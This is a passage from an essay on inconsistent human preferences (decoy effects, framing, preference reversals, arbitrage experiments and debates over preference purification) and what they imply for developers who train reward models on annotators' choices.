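She now expects A to be worth twice as much as B. She would never choose D, but she has learned from it that A's odds are not the worst available and that B's prize is poor even compared with a bad gamble's. If she obeyed independence of irrelevant alternatives, ignored D and picked between A and B at random, she would get 0.28 on average instead of 0.375.

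Suppose she also makes rough estimates, 0.28 for A and 0.30 for B, and gives them the same weight as the feature comparisons. Without D, she values A at 0.25 and B at 0.26, and chooses B. With D, she values A at 0.33 and B at 0.24, and chooses A. If her estimates were very accurate, she would give them nearly all the weight and choose B with or without D. The model therefore fits the petrol experiment, where the decoy's effect faded as people had time to calculate.

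The inference is sound only if the third gamble is a random draw. If a shopkeeper deliberately places D just below A, its position gives no evidence about A and B, which are again worth 0.22 each. A shopper who still reasons the same way can then end up with the worse option. The model can't show whether decoys in real markets usually inform people or mislead them.

To recover this person's values, a learner would have to know what she could perceive, how noisy her estimates were and what sort of options she was used to. Asking her the same question again wouldn't help much, since D would push her towards A every time. A developer who didn't know these things could vary the third option at random, so that it favoured A as often as B and the pushes roughly cancelled out across questions. Most preference data for chatbots come from pairs, so there is no third option on the screen, but an annotator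 who has just read several other answers may still compare the pair with them.

### Ignoring information to limit noise

Limited computation can also produce cycles in people's choices between pairs of options. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic Irrationality Is Optimal during Noisy Decision Making*, studied people who judged options from a rapid series of values. People gave less weight to whichever option had the lower value at each moment, a habit called selective integration.

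Here are three options with the same total, shown over three moments:

| Moment | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a person sees two options' values over three moments and counts the lower value at each moment at half its size. The values are (3, 2, 1) for x, (2, 1, 3) for y and (1, 3, 2) for z, so each option's values add up to 6. Between x and y, she gives x a total of 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5, and y a total of 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. In the same way, y beats z and z beats x, each by 5.5 to 4.5. Tsetsos and colleagues built options of equal value with this circular pattern of wins, and their participants' choices significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

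Selective integration helps because the brain adds some noise after it has totalled the evidence. Suppose one option has values 6, 5 and 4, and another has 5, 4 and 3, so their totals are 15 and 12. If this late noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 to the difference between the totals, a person picks the better option 84 percent of the time. With selective integration the totals become 15 and 6, and the person picks the better option 99.9 percent of the time. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration.

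Selective integration can also lead to worse choices. An option with values 4, 2 and 2 has a higher total than one with values 1, 3 and 3, but selective integration scores the second higher, 6.5 to 6. It tends to overvalue options that often win by small amounts and undervalue those that rarely win but do so by a lot. Whether it is a good strategy depends on how often such pairs occur.

A reward model would correctly give x, y and z equal scores. The forager's cycle also led to equal scores, but those captured nothing of what the animal wanted. The two sets of choices could be identical in a dataset of pairwise comparisons, so a developer could tell them apart only by knowing something about the process behind them, such as what each person looked at and when, or what they expected to be able to choose later.

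### Rules of thumb judged by their results

In his own work, Gigerenzer makes fewer assumptions about the person. He studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information, and compares how well they do at a given task. Arkes and colleagues describe the method in four steps. The researcher identifies the goal, lists the strategies a person could use, describes the environment, and finds out in which environments one strategy reaches the goal better than another.

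One such strategy, take-the-best, is a way of guessing which of two options will do better. A person using it to choose an investment looks first at the most reliable clue. If the clue favours one investment, she chooses it and ignores everything else. If it doesn't, she moves on to the next clue.

Choosing by the first clue that separates two options often gives the same answer as weighing all the clues. Suppose there are four yes-or-no clues worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. The first clue outweighs the other three combined, so if one investment wins on it, adding up the rest cannot change the choice. Arkes and colleagues report a study of 51 environments in which this condition, or one of two similar ones, held in 90 to 97 percent of comparisons. When people have to estimate the weights from only a few examples, the simple rule is likely to do better than the full sum, because it has fewer weights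 to get wrong.

Rules of this family can produce cycles. Tversky's participants roughly followed one such rule with his five gambles, taking the bigger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they weren't. The rule's mistakes reduce average winnings only slightly. Taking the bigger prize from two neighbouring gambles loses 6 to 13 cents on average, while taking the better odds from the first and last gains 38 cents. A more careful person could avoid the small losses, but only by multiplying each prize by its probability.

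Arkes and colleagues still value coherence where it helps with something else. A male fish that sees one rival beat a second, and the second beat a third, can infer that the first is stronger than the third and avoid a dangerous fight. Courts need experts to present evidence consistently so that defendants get equal treatment. In one study, 45 percent of legal professionals found a defendant guilty when they read the DNA evidence as conditional probabilities, and 32 percent when they read the same evidence as counts of people.

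On this version of the reply, the person has no ordering of investments or gambles for a learner to recover from her choices. A developer could learn her heuristic, including which clues she checks and in what order, but a model that imitated it would make the same mistakes and keep using it where it doesn't work. To do better, the developer would need to know the goal the heuristic serves and have some measure of success. The developer could then train the system on results and would hardly need the choices. An assistant that knew its user wanted the best-performing investment would have no reason to stop at the first clue, since it could easily process the others.

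### Who chooses the outcomes

Arkes and colleagues' method begins by identifying the goal, and critics can fairly ask whose goal it is. Health, wealth and accuracy are good, but people trade them off against one another and against other things such as pleasure and loyalty. If a researcher chooses which outcomes count, a finding that people decide well means they do so by the researcher's standards. The foraging models have the same problem because they measure success by survival, which natural selection rewards but which is only part of what people want.

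Arkes and colleagues describe the case of Daniel Merenstein, an American doctor who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient, who decided against it. The patient later died of prostate cancer, his family sued, and the court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Merenstein then began recommending the test to all his male patients, though he had thought the evidence was against it. His new habit is a success if the goal is to avoid lawsuits, but a failure if the goal is his patients' health. A system trained on his recommendations would learn that he favoured the test, and he would probably not want it to advise patients on that basis.

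A doctor who gave one fixed weight to his patients' health and another to his own legal safety could choose coherently, so Arkes and colleagues go too far when they present the case as one in which conflicting goals make coherence impossible. The conflict does show that coherence can't be used to determine which weights are right.

Defenders of the ecological view can reply that judgments of textbook consistency depend just as much on outside values. Sen's argument implies this, since an observer can't say whether the dinner guest was consistent without knowing what she cared about. A researcher who judges people by transitivity alone has also chosen what matters, and that choice is harder to justify than counting deaths or lost money. In many tasks the goal isn't in dispute anyway, as when a doctor wants the right diagnosis or a driver wants cheap petrol.

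The reply is a good defence of people who break the coherence norms, but it helps developers less, because the goal has to come from somewhere other than people's choices. That matters little where people agree on the outcome and someone can measure it. But developers collect preferences mostly for qualities such as tact, which have no agreed measure of success. For those qualities, the people whose choices are in question are also the main source of evidence about the goal.

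## Experiments on context cues and on the cost of inconsistency

The ecological reply rests on two claims that experiments can test. The first is that people whose preferences change with the context are responding to useful information in it, and the second is that inconsistency does them little harm. Psychologists have found good evidence for the first claim in several classic violations of the coherence norms, but they have also found people responding to context that contains no information. Hardly anyone has tested the second claim.

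### What wording and defaults give away

Most people think better of a medical treatment with a 90 percent survival rate than of one with a 10 percent mortality rate. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so this violates the norm of description invariance. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that the norm should apply only when the descriptions are also equivalent in information, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used.

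Ordinary descriptions often fail this test, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a four-ounce cup with two ounces of liquid in it "half empty" if it used to be full. They are also more likely to quote a new treatment's survival rate, rather than its mortality rate, if the treatment saves more patients than the old one. Suppose doctors quote the survival rate 80 percent of the time for treatments that are better than usual, and 40 percent of the time for those that are worse. A patient who initially thinks the two kinds are equally common should put the chance of a better treatment at two thirds if she hears a survival rate, and at one quarter if she hears a mortality rate. The two descriptions should therefore give her different opinions of the treatment, as they do in the experiments.

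Policymakers can reveal their opinions through the defaults they set. In the United States, people are not organ donors unless they sign up. Some other countries count everyone as a donor unless they opt out, and far more people there are donors. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants imagined setting their state's policy, those willing to be donors were much more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned which default some policymakers had picked, and took a donor default as a sign that the policymakers approved of donation.

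About a third of the undergraduates in this research were unsure whether they wanted to be donors. For them, staying with the default is a bit like taking advice, which is sensible but makes their choices poor evidence of what they want. An AI system trained on who stays on the donor register would partly learn the policymakers' opinion of donation.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

Sher and McKenzie judge context-dependent choices by a standard they call dynamic coherence, which requires a context to change preferences exactly as much as it changes the beliefs relevant to them. To test whether choices meet this standard, researchers have to measure the changes in preferences and beliefs separately.

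*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2014 hiring experiment by Sher and McKenzie. Candidate A has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in a language called YT. Candidate B has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. YT is fictional, so participants couldn't know how much experience was normal. When each participant saw only one candidate, A received the higher salary on average. When participants saw both, they gave B more. The preference reversed with the method of asking, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had found with bets.

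Sher and McKenzie suspected that participants were using the candidates to guess what was normal. Someone who sees only A may assume that 10 programs is about average, and someone who sees only B may assume the same of 70. Neither candidate then stands out for experience, so A looks stronger because of its better grades. Someone who sees both can tell that 70 programs is a lot compared with 10.

The experiment had two groups. Participants in the first, the modelers, saw A, B or both, and estimated low, average and high levels of YT experience among all the applicants. Their estimates differed sharply depending on whom they had seen. Sher and McKenzie then gave each modeler's estimates, as background information, to a participant in the second group, a recipient, who evaluated a single candidate. Recipients gave B the higher salary when the estimates came from modelers who had seen both candidates,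 and A the higher salary when they came from modelers who had seen only one.

All the recipients did the same task and only the background estimates differed, so the method of asking can't explain why their salaries reversed. The experiment shows that guesses about what is normal are enough to produce the reversal, though something else may also contribute when people see the candidates themselves.

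*The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) reports a study that used the same design to test the effect of wording. Some modelers read the percentage of shots a basketball player had made, and others read the percentage he had missed. Those who read about shots made guessed lower success rates for other players, which made this player look better. Recipients saw these guesses with a full, neutral description of the player and rated him higher when the guess came from a modeler who had read about shots made. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, reacted less to the wording. Knowledge of basketball made no difference when the question was about medicine.

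This may help explain why ratings and pairwise picks of chatbot answers disagreed so often in Bansal and colleagues' data. An annotator who rates a single answer has to guess how good such answers usually are, and seeing a second answer can change that guess. McKenzie and colleagues advise people who design choices to supply this kind of information, such as the average score on an unfamiliar test when someone is judging an applicant who took it. A developer could test the explanation by showing annotators a poor, a typical and an excellent answer before they start. If ratings and picks then agreed much more often, annotators' lack of knowledge about typical answers would have caused much of the disagreement, and the developer could train on judgments from better-informed annotators.

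### Cycles and decoys among unfamiliar products

Guesses about what is normal can also produce cycles. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie with three sound systems and three made-up features:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Of the three features, A is better than B on two, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. Someone who sees only A and B can't tell that A's sound depth of 17 is unimpressive next to C's 29. She may reasonably conclude that A is good on depth and power, and choose it. If she has forgotten these figures by the time she sees the next pair, she will have equally good reasons to choose B over C and C over A. She could rank all three systems in a transitive order at each moment, but the order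 depends on which pair she is looking at.

In repeated choices among these systems, a third of the participants significantly violated the triangle inequality. More than half did so in another task with some values missing. Both rates are much higher than those Regenwetter and colleagues found in earlier experiments. Random mixtures of transitive orderings satisfy the inequality only if the mixture stays the same from pair to pair, and here the ordering depends on the pair. Someone who always chose as described above would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, while the inequality allows at most 1.

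However, a person who picks the system that is better on more features, without inferring anything, would make the same choices. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling people the usual range of each feature. Someone who had been guessing the range would then judge all three systems by a fixed standard, while someone counting features would still choose in a cycle.

Inference also accounts for much of the decoy effect with consumer products. In a 1997 experiment by Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer, people first compared their own tastes with those of other consumers. They then saw sets of two or three products and estimated how each compared with the rest of the market. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much a third product should change each person's choice between the other two. A week later, the participants made their actual choices. The third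 product affected these choices somewhat more than predicted, so most but not all of the effect was consistent with reasonable inference.

### Responding to cues that contain no information

Reading meaning into someone's choice of wording is a mistake when that choice carries no information. Leong asked 439 students to imagine recruiting for a basketball team and to rate a player who had either made 40 percent of his shots or missed 60 percent. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and half that a computer had chosen it at random. Leong found no sign that the wording affected ratings less when it was random, though with about 110 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Two more experiments, in which a torn label on a packet of beef affected which description a friend could read out, also found that the reason for the wording made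 no difference.

Dynamic coherence can't detect this kind of mistake, because it tests whether preferences follow beliefs and not whether the beliefs are justified. Sher and McKenzie had suggested an analogy for the mistake, in which Sue may still look happy to Bob even if he knows that the corners of her mouth curl up because of a nervous disorder.

People did change their behaviour in a game that Leong ran with 146 students in pairs. One student in each pair saw two cups and described the first by how full or how empty it was, and the other guessed whether it was fuller or emptier than the second. When both earned a point for a correct guess, the guessers were right 77.6 percent of the time. When the describers earned points for wrong guesses instead, they stopped choosing their words according to the second cup, and the guessers stopped responding systematically to the wording. People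 may therefore find it easier to ignore a cue when they are playing against its sender than when someone tells them it is meaningless.

Decoys can also influence people when they contain no information. In most earlier experiments the two main options were about equally good, so no one lost anything by following the decoy. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, made one option better. In one version, people read descriptions of gambles such as a 12 percent chance of 83 points, worth about 10 points on average, and a 48 percent chance of 42 points, worth about 20. A decoy was slightly worse than one of the two gambles. It still shifted choices when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other, but not when it was worth four times as much. When coloured grids represented the odds and prizes, the decoy had some effect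 even when one gamble was worth four times as much.

Some of the results for large differences depend on leaving out participants who often chose the decoy itself. Participants also had little reason to be careful, because they received no feedback and their choices didn't affect the £7 or course credit they got for taking part. Each pair of gambles appeared equally often with the decoy beside either one, so the decoy's position gave no hint about which was better. If people follow decoys because decoys are usually informative, as the model by Howes and colleagues assumes, participants were relying on a normally useful cue that didn't help in this experiment.

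People sometimes notice what a phrase implies and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences like "girls do just as well as boys at math", which suggests that boys set the standard. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys perform equally well, and then said which group was naturally better at maths. Most people cited such a sentence as an influence on their answer. Among them, 51 percent chose boys if the report had compared girls with boys, and 29 percent if it had compared boys with girls. Among the rest, the figures were 77 and 35 percent. However, people who were better at spotting implied meanings were generally more likely to follow them.

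In a second experiment, with groups that have no such stereotype, naming the sentence made no difference. So people seem to discount an implication when they recognise it and object to it. An annotator's first reaction to a text may therefore include an inference that she would reject if she noticed it.

Inference from context explains only some violations of the coherence norms, because it works only when a person lacks information that the context could supply. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students knew all the odds and prizes, and the same students both priced the bets and chose between them, so guesses about what is normal can't easily explain their reversals. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects* leaves open whether speakers' habits can explain the reversal in the problem about a disease that threatens 600 people.

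### The search for evidence of harm

McKenzie and colleagues compare context effects with an optical illusion in which two drawn tabletops of the same size look different because the brain interprets the drawing as a scene with depth. They mention a man who lost his sight at the age of three, regained it forty years later, and saw the tabletops as equal because he had trouble seeing depth in pictures. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, add that people rarely meet optical illusions outside the laboratory and seldom lose anything by them, and they think the same of illusions in judgement. That seems to understate the harm from illusions in judgement, because shops, advertisers and websites design their prices, defaults and descriptions to influence people, while almost nobody profits from optical illusions.

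Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that incoherent choices harm people. They found 107 articles on money pumps, but none showed anyone being repeatedly exploited because of cyclic choices among three or more options. An experimenter did take Lichtenstein and Slovic's student through a money pump, but only to show him how it worked.

They found almost as little evidence that violating other coherence norms harms people. Hundreds of studies show that wording affects choices, but only some negotiation experiments measured any resulting loss, and a few of these counted towards business students' grades. Among 200 publications on independence of irrelevant alternatives, none showed that violating it harmed anyone. Farmer and colleagues' experiment, published after this search, shows that a decoy can lead people to choose a gamble worth half as much, although the participants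 had nothing at stake.

Arkes and colleagues also wrote to about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list and asked for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people's hypothetical bets implied that two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all.

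They warn that inconsistency may have costs even though there is little evidence of them. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or they may have looked for costs, found none and been unable to publish the result. The search for money pumps would also miss simpler losses. Someone who refuses to sell the $ bet for less than $5.50 will turn down $5 for a bet that pays $3.85 on average, which loses her an average of $1.15 without any cycle of trades.

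Arkes and colleagues also cite two studies in which coherence wasn't associated with better results. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, almost all economists, for estimates about a prostate cancer test. The consistency of their estimates didn't correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist was also the least accurate. Berg, Eckel and Johnson studied more than 800 people and found that those who made inconsistent choices over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did neither. The second result is harder to interpret, because someone who knowingly takes a smaller sum sooner earns less without making a mistake.

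### Preference reversals when people trade

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversal and related topics. Only four had tested whether people who reversed their preferences then lost money because of it. In all four, the experimenters used arbitrage. They traded with participants in a way that took money from anyone whose choices and prices disagreed:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that 33 percent of answers were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5 percent after the ninth.
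- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 afterwards in groups that faced at most two trades. In a group with no limit, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found no drop in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average cost of each one fell by 39 percent.

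These experiments show that preference reversals can cost people money, but people soon learn to avoid most of the loss. But the conditions for learning were unusually good. Each participant saw a loss at once, knew which trades had caused it, and then faced the same kind of problem again. People choosing a pension, a surgeon or a house get slower feedback, and usually less of it.

The evidence is more mixed when people trade but no one takes advantage of their reversals. Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for bets in an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the number of reversals dropped substantially over five rounds. Arkes and colleagues also cite studies in which real money made reversals less common, but they report that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline when people compared P bets and $ bets six times for real money.

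Arkes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) in which market experience eliminated the usual reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet, became more common. Braga and colleagues attributed this to a feature of their procedure. Experience of losing may also matter, because someone who has owned a $ bet a few times will mostly have seen it lose and might then price it too low.

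### Whether trading reveals a preference or creates one

Fewer preference reversals after trading don't show that people have discovered what they really prefer, although economists sometimes hope that markets teach them this. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student could protect himself from arbitrage by asking less for the $ bet than for the P bet, or by choosing the $ bet from now on. Either change would make him consistent, but the two would leave him with opposite preferences. A developer could let annotators trade until their reversals disappeared and then train a reward model on the result, but the model would fit the student's new answers perfectly in both cases.

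Arbitrage makes people lose money when their answers contradict each other, but it doesn't show which answer was wrong. It could hardly do so with these two bets, because their average payoffs differ by only one cent. Someone who sells or plays a few $ bets may learn that they usually pay less than she expected, and a lower price would then reflect a corrected belief. But whether she prefers a likely $4 to an unlikely $16 is a matter of taste, which trading can't settle.

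If trading revealed a preference that people already had, they should end up with the same preference whichever market they used. The results so far don't fit that well, since arbitrage removed most preference reversals, one market reversed their direction, and another series of choices for real money left them unchanged. Researchers could test this more strictly by having the same people trade under two different sets of rules, several weeks apart, and checking whether each person's final ranking of the bets was the same. In a similar test of reconsidered choices, Benjamin and colleagues found that people became much more consistent within a session but only slightly more consistent between sessions, and traders might well do the same.

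A preference that trading helped to create may still be worth serving. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people don't need a ready-made opinion about everything and can sensibly construct a preference on the spot. Such a preference meets all three conditions for a learnable target if the person had good information when she formed it, keeps it, and stands by it later. But a developer who helps to create preferences also shapes what the model learns, and needs to be careful about how. Explaining what chatbot answers are usually like would give annotators a better basis for their preferences, while fining them for contradictions would give them a reason to adopt any rule that is easy to follow. For example, they could avoid every fine by always choosing the shorter answer.

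## The dispute over whether coherent preferences lie beneath choices

Economists who hope that markets teach people what they really prefer assume that people have underlying preferences to discover. Both defences of inconsistent people, the noise reply and the ecological reply, rest on the same assumption in their more optimistic versions. In the first, Nora has an order of preference and sometimes misreports it. In the second, the forager and the dinner guest have steady goals that an observer could work out from their circumstances. If the assumption is false, a developer could correct every error in a person's answers and still find no ordering to learn.

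### How economists purify preferences

Economists have a similar problem because they usually measure people's welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied, which is difficult if those preferences contradict one another. The standard solution in behavioural economics, the branch that draws on psychology, is preference purification. It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences the person would have had without reasoning errors. The best-known version is in *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Thaler and Sunstein want to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

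Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a more exact method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about medical gambles. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and how much extra weight they put on losses, then sets both distortions to zero and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. A developer could treat annotators the same way, by fitting a model of their biases and then removing the biases.

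This works well when everyone agrees what the right answer is. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to find the cheapest, and nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. The right answer is less clear when people value a coffee mug. In a 1990 experiment, students who already had a mug typically valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

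### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues test the idea of purification on an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter and would pay a little extra for it. The manager has read *Nudge* and wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he made no errors. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who is the same as Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information. Purification can help the manager only if SuperReasoner would pick the same dessert however the counter was arranged.

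SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also has to decide how much health the enjoyment is worth. He could calculate the answer if a formula settled that, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. If his reasoning leaves the ranking open, he still can't conclude that the cake is better when it is at the front, because he knows that a dessert's place on the counter doesn't affect its value.

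But he has Joe's feelings, which draw him to whatever is at the front. His self-control would let him resist if he had concluded that the other dessert was better, but he hasn't. He can therefore follow the feeling without making any error in reasoning, and his choice can depend on the layout just as Joe's does.

Someone could object that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. The manager couldn't find out what that ranking would be, and it would be hard to call it Joe's.

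Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioural economists treat people as rational agents trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell's limited attention and weak will, but nobody has explained how the agent inside arrives at consistent preferences. One candidate for this agent is System 2, the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists contrast with fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues answer that System 2 evolved later and mostly helps System 1 with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason to think it can produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

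The argument shows that a person without reasoning errors might still lack a ranking, but people may sometimes have one. Most of Birnbaum's participants made steady and usually transitive choices, so they plausibly did have orderings of those gambles, at least as the screen presented them. The argument is a much stronger objection to the hope of finding a single ordering behind answers that change systematically with the layout, the wording or the method of asking.

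### Hausman's reply and later concession

The term "preference purification" comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defended the practice. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claim that purification has no psychological basis. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for an imaginary, perfectly rational person.) He describes a Joe who cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that health matters more to Joe than sweets, and that he would choose fruit if he were rational. Joe himself could confirm or dispute this, so the conclusion doesn't depend on imagining a second Joe inside him.

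Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied to Hausman in the same journal issue with *'On the Econ within'*. They say the "inner rational agent" refers to an assumed ability to reason without errors and so reach preferences that don't vary with context, not to a belief among economists in a little person inside the head. They argue that Hausman's example still relies on this assumption.

They fill in Joe's story to show why. He cares about his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, if he had too little money for the cake, he might equally regret having to eat the fruit. Someone who treats only the first regret as a sign of his true preference has already assumed that Joe reasons correctly in front of the mirror and not in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which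 setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

Hausman had also suggested asking people for their preferences in unbiased settings. Infante and colleagues reply by pointing to preference reversals, where choosing and pricing both look unbiased and nothing shows which reveals the true ranking.

The reply shows that a single regret is weak evidence, but it assumes that Joe's opinion of himself changes with his surroundings. Some people may regret the cake in front of the mirror, on the way to lunch and while eating it. A developer could test this by asking the same person about the cake in several settings. Given the Cornell experiment, it would be risky to assume that the answers match.

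Hausman later changed his mind, and *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) concedes that Infante and colleagues were right about Thaler and Sunstein. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Once we correct her belief, we can see that drinking it was a mistake by her own preferences. Hausman contrasts her with his friend Mary, who is nearly diabetic and regrets taking a second helping of chocolate mousse the night before. Mary knew what was in the mousse, so there is no false belief to correct. An economist who purifies her choice has to decide which of her two rankings is the real one. Hausman now thinks that in cases like hers, economists "are inventing a preference ordering where none exists".

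He proposes judging such choices by ordinary rules of thumb instead, for example that fruit is healthier than mousse and that being healthier is good for most people. These rules justify putting fruit at the front of the counter because anyone who wants cake can still take it.

An AI system could learn such rules without any preference data. But there are few uncontroversial rules about how tactful or blunt an answer should be, and developers use preference data to settle that kind of question. Hausman's argument also depends on nudges being weak. It would not justify an assistant ordering Mary's dinner for her based on what is good for most people.

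### The closest coherent version of a person

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, suggests that defenders of purification should think of purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have, and would have if she were rational, even if she doesn't have them now. Thoma cites Lukas Beck's 2023 defence of purification, which relies on structural rationality. A person is structurally rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came by them.

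Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes all fit together but otherwise differ from hers as little as possible. This definition does not assume that she has an inner agent who already holds those preferences. Similarly, a copy editor who finds two dates for the same event in a manuscript can see that something needs correcting without believing that the writer secretly had the right date in mind.

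Beck faces the same difficulty as the copy editor, who may not know which date to change. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes this means choosing fruit over cake, knows that the choice is hers, and intends to choose the cake. She could make her attitudes fit together with a single change, either by replacing her intention to choose the cake or by dropping her intention to stay healthy. Beck breaks such ties with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. These beliefs only break ties, so a woman's consistent preference for cake still counts as good evidence that cake is good for her.

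This account comes closest to what developers already do. They could approximate it by fitting the expected utility model that best matches a person's choices, much as they fit a reward model to comparisons. But the model that reverses the fewest choices may not be the one that least changes what the person cares about. If several models match equally well, the developer would use outside values to choose among them under Beck's tie-breaker.

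### Several repairs for the same choices

Thoma thinks such ties are common and that purification can't avoid them. Thoma grants that expected utility theory is correct and that rational people should have complete, consistent preferences. But it doesn't follow that there is one particular set of consistent preferences each person should have, an inference Thoma calls the precision fallacy. If a person's attitudes are vague, it may be that neither they nor the theory determines how to make them precise.

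One of Thoma's examples involves someone choosing between three flats:

- Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute.
- Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute.
- Flat E is large and a medium distance from nature, with a long commute.

She picks whichever flat is better on more features, so she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. To repair the cycle, give each flat 2 points for the best of the three on a feature, 1 for the middle and 0 for the worst. If all three features count equally, every flat scores 3. The totals change if one feature counts double:

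| | Size | Commute | Nature | Total, size double | Total, nature double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Flat D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Flat E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If size counts double, her order is E, D, C, which matches two of her choices and reverses her choice of C over E. If nature counts double, her order is C, E, D, which also matches two choices but reverses her choice of D over C. Each ordering is transitive and repairs her choices by changing one of them, but flat C is the worst in the first and the best in the second. Counting the commute double gives a third repair, with D at the top. We can't tell from her choices which repair is right, and if she has never settled how much size matters compared with nature, we may not be able to tell from anything else about her either.

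Calling her indifferent between flats C and D wouldn't help. If she were exactly indifferent, any improvement to D would make her choose it, but she may stay undecided even if D gets a little bigger, like the traveller who couldn't decide between Paris and Rome.

The same thing happens with gambles. Infante and colleagues describe how the statistician Leonard Savage answered two questions from the economist Maurice Allais:

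- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000

Savage first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He then preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of $500,000 be 1 and that of $2,500,000 be v. The first preference requires 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v must be below 1.1. The second requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. He could become consistent by switching his first answer, which would make him bolder, or his second, which would make him more cautious.

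Savage treated the prizes as 100 lottery tickets and saw that 89 of them made no difference to either choice. He then asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he changed his second answer and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues object that this new question was one more context, in which he happened to feel surer of himself. Other reflections might have led him to change his first answer instead and take the riskier option both times.

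Some inconsistencies are plain mistakes rather than results of vagueness, and Thoma doesn't claim otherwise. The claim that people often have no settled attitude to risk is a hypothesis, with some support from the Cornell students who declined to rank their options because they didn't know what they preferred.

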